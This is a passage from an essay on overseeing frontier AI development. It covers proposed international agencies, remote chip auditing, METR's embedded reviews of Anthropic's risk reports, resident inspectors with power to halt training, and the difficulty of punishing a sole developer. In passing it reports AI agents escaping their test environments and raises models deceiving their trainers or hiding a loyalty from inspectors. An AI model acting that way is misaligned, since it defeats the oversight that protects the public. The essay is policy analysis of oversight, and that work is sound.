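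Hassabis has suggested a similar arrangement with a third body. A CERN for AGI would build the systems, a body like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects, and a body like the United Nations would let many countries help decide how to use the systems. At Davos in January 2026, in remarks quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, he described the laboratory's role as doing "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, economists and social scientists taking part. He also said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards.

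Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the work among four institutions:

- National regulators would oversee the companies on their territory. At first a company would only notify the regulator of a large training run. Later it might need approval in advance, as it would for a rocket launch.
- The International AI Agency would bring the national rules into line and check that countries enforced them.
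- A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the best AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

Belfield expects this to take years or decades. It also depends on training still needing enormous numbers of chips, since a breakthrough in algorithms or in training across scattered sites would weaken all four institutions.

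The plan doesn't separate the functions completely. Like the IAEA, the agency would have to promote research and access as well as enforce safeguards. An agency that wants to give poorer countries access to a model has some reason to judge it safe, so the two tasks would be better placed in separate departments, at least.

Another problem with the chip agreement is that its main sanction would be weakest against the most powerful developer. The agency could threaten most countries with losing their chip imports, but the United States designs most of the chips and would lead the partnership that trained the models.

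Other high-risk laboratories have faced the same conflict of interest. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses high-containment biology laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, as a model for governing an international AI laboratory. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) both runs such laboratories and helps regulate them. To reduce the conflict, the Department of Agriculture leads inspections of the CDC's own laboratories.

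### What an outsider can see

An overseer can learn a lot about a laboratory's computers without entering it. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The method protects secrets because the auditor learns nothing about the calculation itself.

The same feature limits its use. It could help expose a secret project breaking a ban, but not show whether the model in a declared run had begun to deceive its trainers. The one laboratory exempt from the ban would therefore need closer inspection by people who could read its logs and question its staff.

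Anthropic's 2026 work with METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, shows how much the level of access matters. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it.

On 20 October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different question, how likely misaligned models were to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far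 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact parts of it, but did neither. Still, reviewers who saw only the internal report depended on what Anthropic's staff had chosen to write.

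Anthropic later gave six METR employees closer access, including company laptops, desks and internal tools, roughly on a par with its own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes under this arrangement. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

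METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this study, though, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

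One small known difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report is how they describe the speed-up. The public version gave it as "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

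If that threshold had been a legal trigger for a halt, a regulator with only the public version might not have known there was anything to dispute. A national project could have a stronger reason for secrecy. It would have no domestic rivals, but the government could classify the same evidence to keep it from China. The public version might then contain almost nothing, so Congress would need members and staff with clearance to read the full findings.

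Having to prepare records for outside reviewers can also lead a developer to problems it has missed. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests found three escapes but overlooked a set of records. Staff came across those records in August while assembling material for METR, and this led them to a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

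### Amodei's plan for evaluators and government power

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI progress had to slow so that safety work could keep up. He asked every frontier company to host outside evaluators with employee-level access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

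Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, because METR had too few people and Anthropic could take back whatever authority it gave them. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

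The later ban on vetoes addresses part of this criticism, but METR still cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Bank supervisors can give orders to banks, but even they don't always act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve.

In November Amodei proposed a law that would make more of this compulsory. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, undergo outside tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it isn't feasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

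Under an earlier Anthropic framework, evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient evaluator, The Decoder reported. This would work less well with a single developer, because a private evaluator would have only one possible client and would depend on it financially even if assignments were fair. Public money could pay for the evaluators instead.

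The government's power to block training depends heavily on what it would have to prove first. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If the law demanded proof that a catastrophe was likely, an engineer on the night shift could not supply it within an hour. A short halt should need only reasonable suspicion, and the burden of proof could then shift to the developer before training resumed.

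Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether AI companies should police themselves at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei agrees big technology companies should not regulate themselves. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and could pass a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

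### Whether resident inspectors could do the job

There are three good arguments for keeping oversight inside the project. A model may become dangerous during training, before any outside agency has tested it. Every additional person with access to the project's methods could leak them. And a dangerous run might have to stop within minutes, while an outside committee might need days to meet. Together, these arguments make a strong case against quarterly inspections, but a much weaker one against inspectors who work in the building every day and can stop a run themselves.

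A resident inspector could watch training as it happened and receive the same automatic alarms as the staff. When an OpenAI agent escaped in September 2026, human reviewers got the alarm within about 18 minutes, and the person who receives such an alarm need not work for the developer. But the inspector would need the skill to understand it. The consultants of 1946 feared that inspectors without experience of the technology would miss new dangers. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by hiring people who had trained frontier models and by running experiments on smaller ones.

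Secrecy is a weak objection to admitting a few domestic inspectors. If the project employed 300 researchers, in line with Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few hundred, six inspectors would add 2 percent to the number of people with access. The inspectors could read logs on the project's computers without taking copies of the weights.

Foreign inspectors raise a harder problem because, with full access to a project, they could learn how to build the same system. The United States and China would each worry about this with the other's inspectors. An international agency might therefore have to rely on less intrusive checks, such as counting chips and confirming that a run had stopped, and leave the close inspection of models to national inspectors. Other countries would then have to trust those inspectors, and they would have even less reason to trust an internal board that belonged to the project.

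Speed matters much more for stopping a run than for restarting it. The law could let an inspector order a halt of, say, 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, while the project and an outside agency examined the evidence. Only the agency could extend the halt, and a court could review a long one. This adapts Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that longer pauses need more senior approval, but gives the later decisions to the agency and the court instead of the project.

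An inspector provides another route for the warning. In the earlier invented example, the engineer and the duty officer stopped the run 81 percent of the time. If an inspector independently caught half of the remaining cases, the figure would rise to about 90 percent. The inspector would add much less if they learned of problems only from the engineer or never questioned the project managers' explanations.

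A regulator with the legal power to stop something may not use it. In 2001 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio might have dangerous cracks, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the Commission, which had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, let the reactor run until the middle of February. The following month, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Commission's inspector general later concluded that the Commission had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner money.

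The Commission gave way even though it was independent of the plant's owner. Inspectors who answered to the president would face more pressure if the president also owned the project and wanted it to reach AGI before China. They could be more independent if they answered to an agency with fixed terms and its own funding, and had to report to Congress each halt to a run and each refusal to halt one. They should also move to other jobs every few years, before they came to see the project's staff mainly as colleagues. That would be harder with only one laboratory to inspect, so some would have to rotate into research or testing.

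Resident inspectors could therefore provide most of the benefits of internal oversight, as long as they could stop a run and worked for an employer outside the project. The project would still need its own auditors and procedure for halting a run, because its engineers would usually see a problem first.

### Who can punish the only developer

A regulator can threaten an ordinary company with closure partly because other companies can serve its customers. Halting a country's only AI developer harms the country more, and deters the developer less, than halting one of several. Suppose a country has four equally large developers and the regulator halts one. The country temporarily loses about a quarter of its frontier development, and the halted company may lose customers for good. If there is only one developer, a halt stops all the country's frontier development, but the customers have nowhere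 else to go and will come back afterwards.

The regulator could make a pause less disruptive by halting only new training. Hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models, so a pause of several months would not shut down the services they relied on. A country that feared a foreign rival would still worry about losing ground during the pause.

Fines would have little effect on a government project, because the money would move from one public account to another. Penalties for individuals make more sense. Congress could make it a crime to conceal evidence from an inspector, and the inspectorate could bar a manager from the project. But a president who wanted the project to ignore its inspectors could promise pardons to the staff.

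The government could also replace the organisation that ran the laboratory. The University of California had managed Los Alamos since 1943, but after a series of safety and security failures the government opened the contract to competition. A new consortium took over in 2006, and another replaced it in 2018 after further failures. The university was a partner in both consortiums, and most of the staff stayed. The government could not easily have replaced several thousand people who knew how to design nuclear weapons.

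A monopoly would also leave inspectors with no other developer to compare against. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let the nonprofit assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. If one company says that closer monitoring of its agents is impossible, an evaluator can check whether another company already does it. With a single developer, inspectors would have to work out for themselves what was possible.

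Inspectors might not even have independent tools. Anthropic used Claude to examine the 9.2 million records flagged by the first stage of its wider search, far more than people could have read. An inspectorate would need similar help. If the project were the only developer of AI good enough for the job, inspectors would have to rely on a model trained by the people they were inspecting, and that model could conceal a hidden loyalty. If there were several developers, inspectors could check the result with a competitor's model.

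In 1952 the United States added a second developer to its government monopoly on nuclear weapons by opening a laboratory at Livermore, California. Scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos, the first laboratory, have long reviewed each other's designs. Two AGI laboratories with separate managers could likewise check each other's safety cases, supply inspectors with a second model, and take over some work if one had to close. But Livermore's founders wanted a second laboratory mainly because they thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. A second AGI laboratory could start the same kind of race unless both laboratories needed the inspectorate's approval for each larger training run. It would also give thieves another set of weights to steal.
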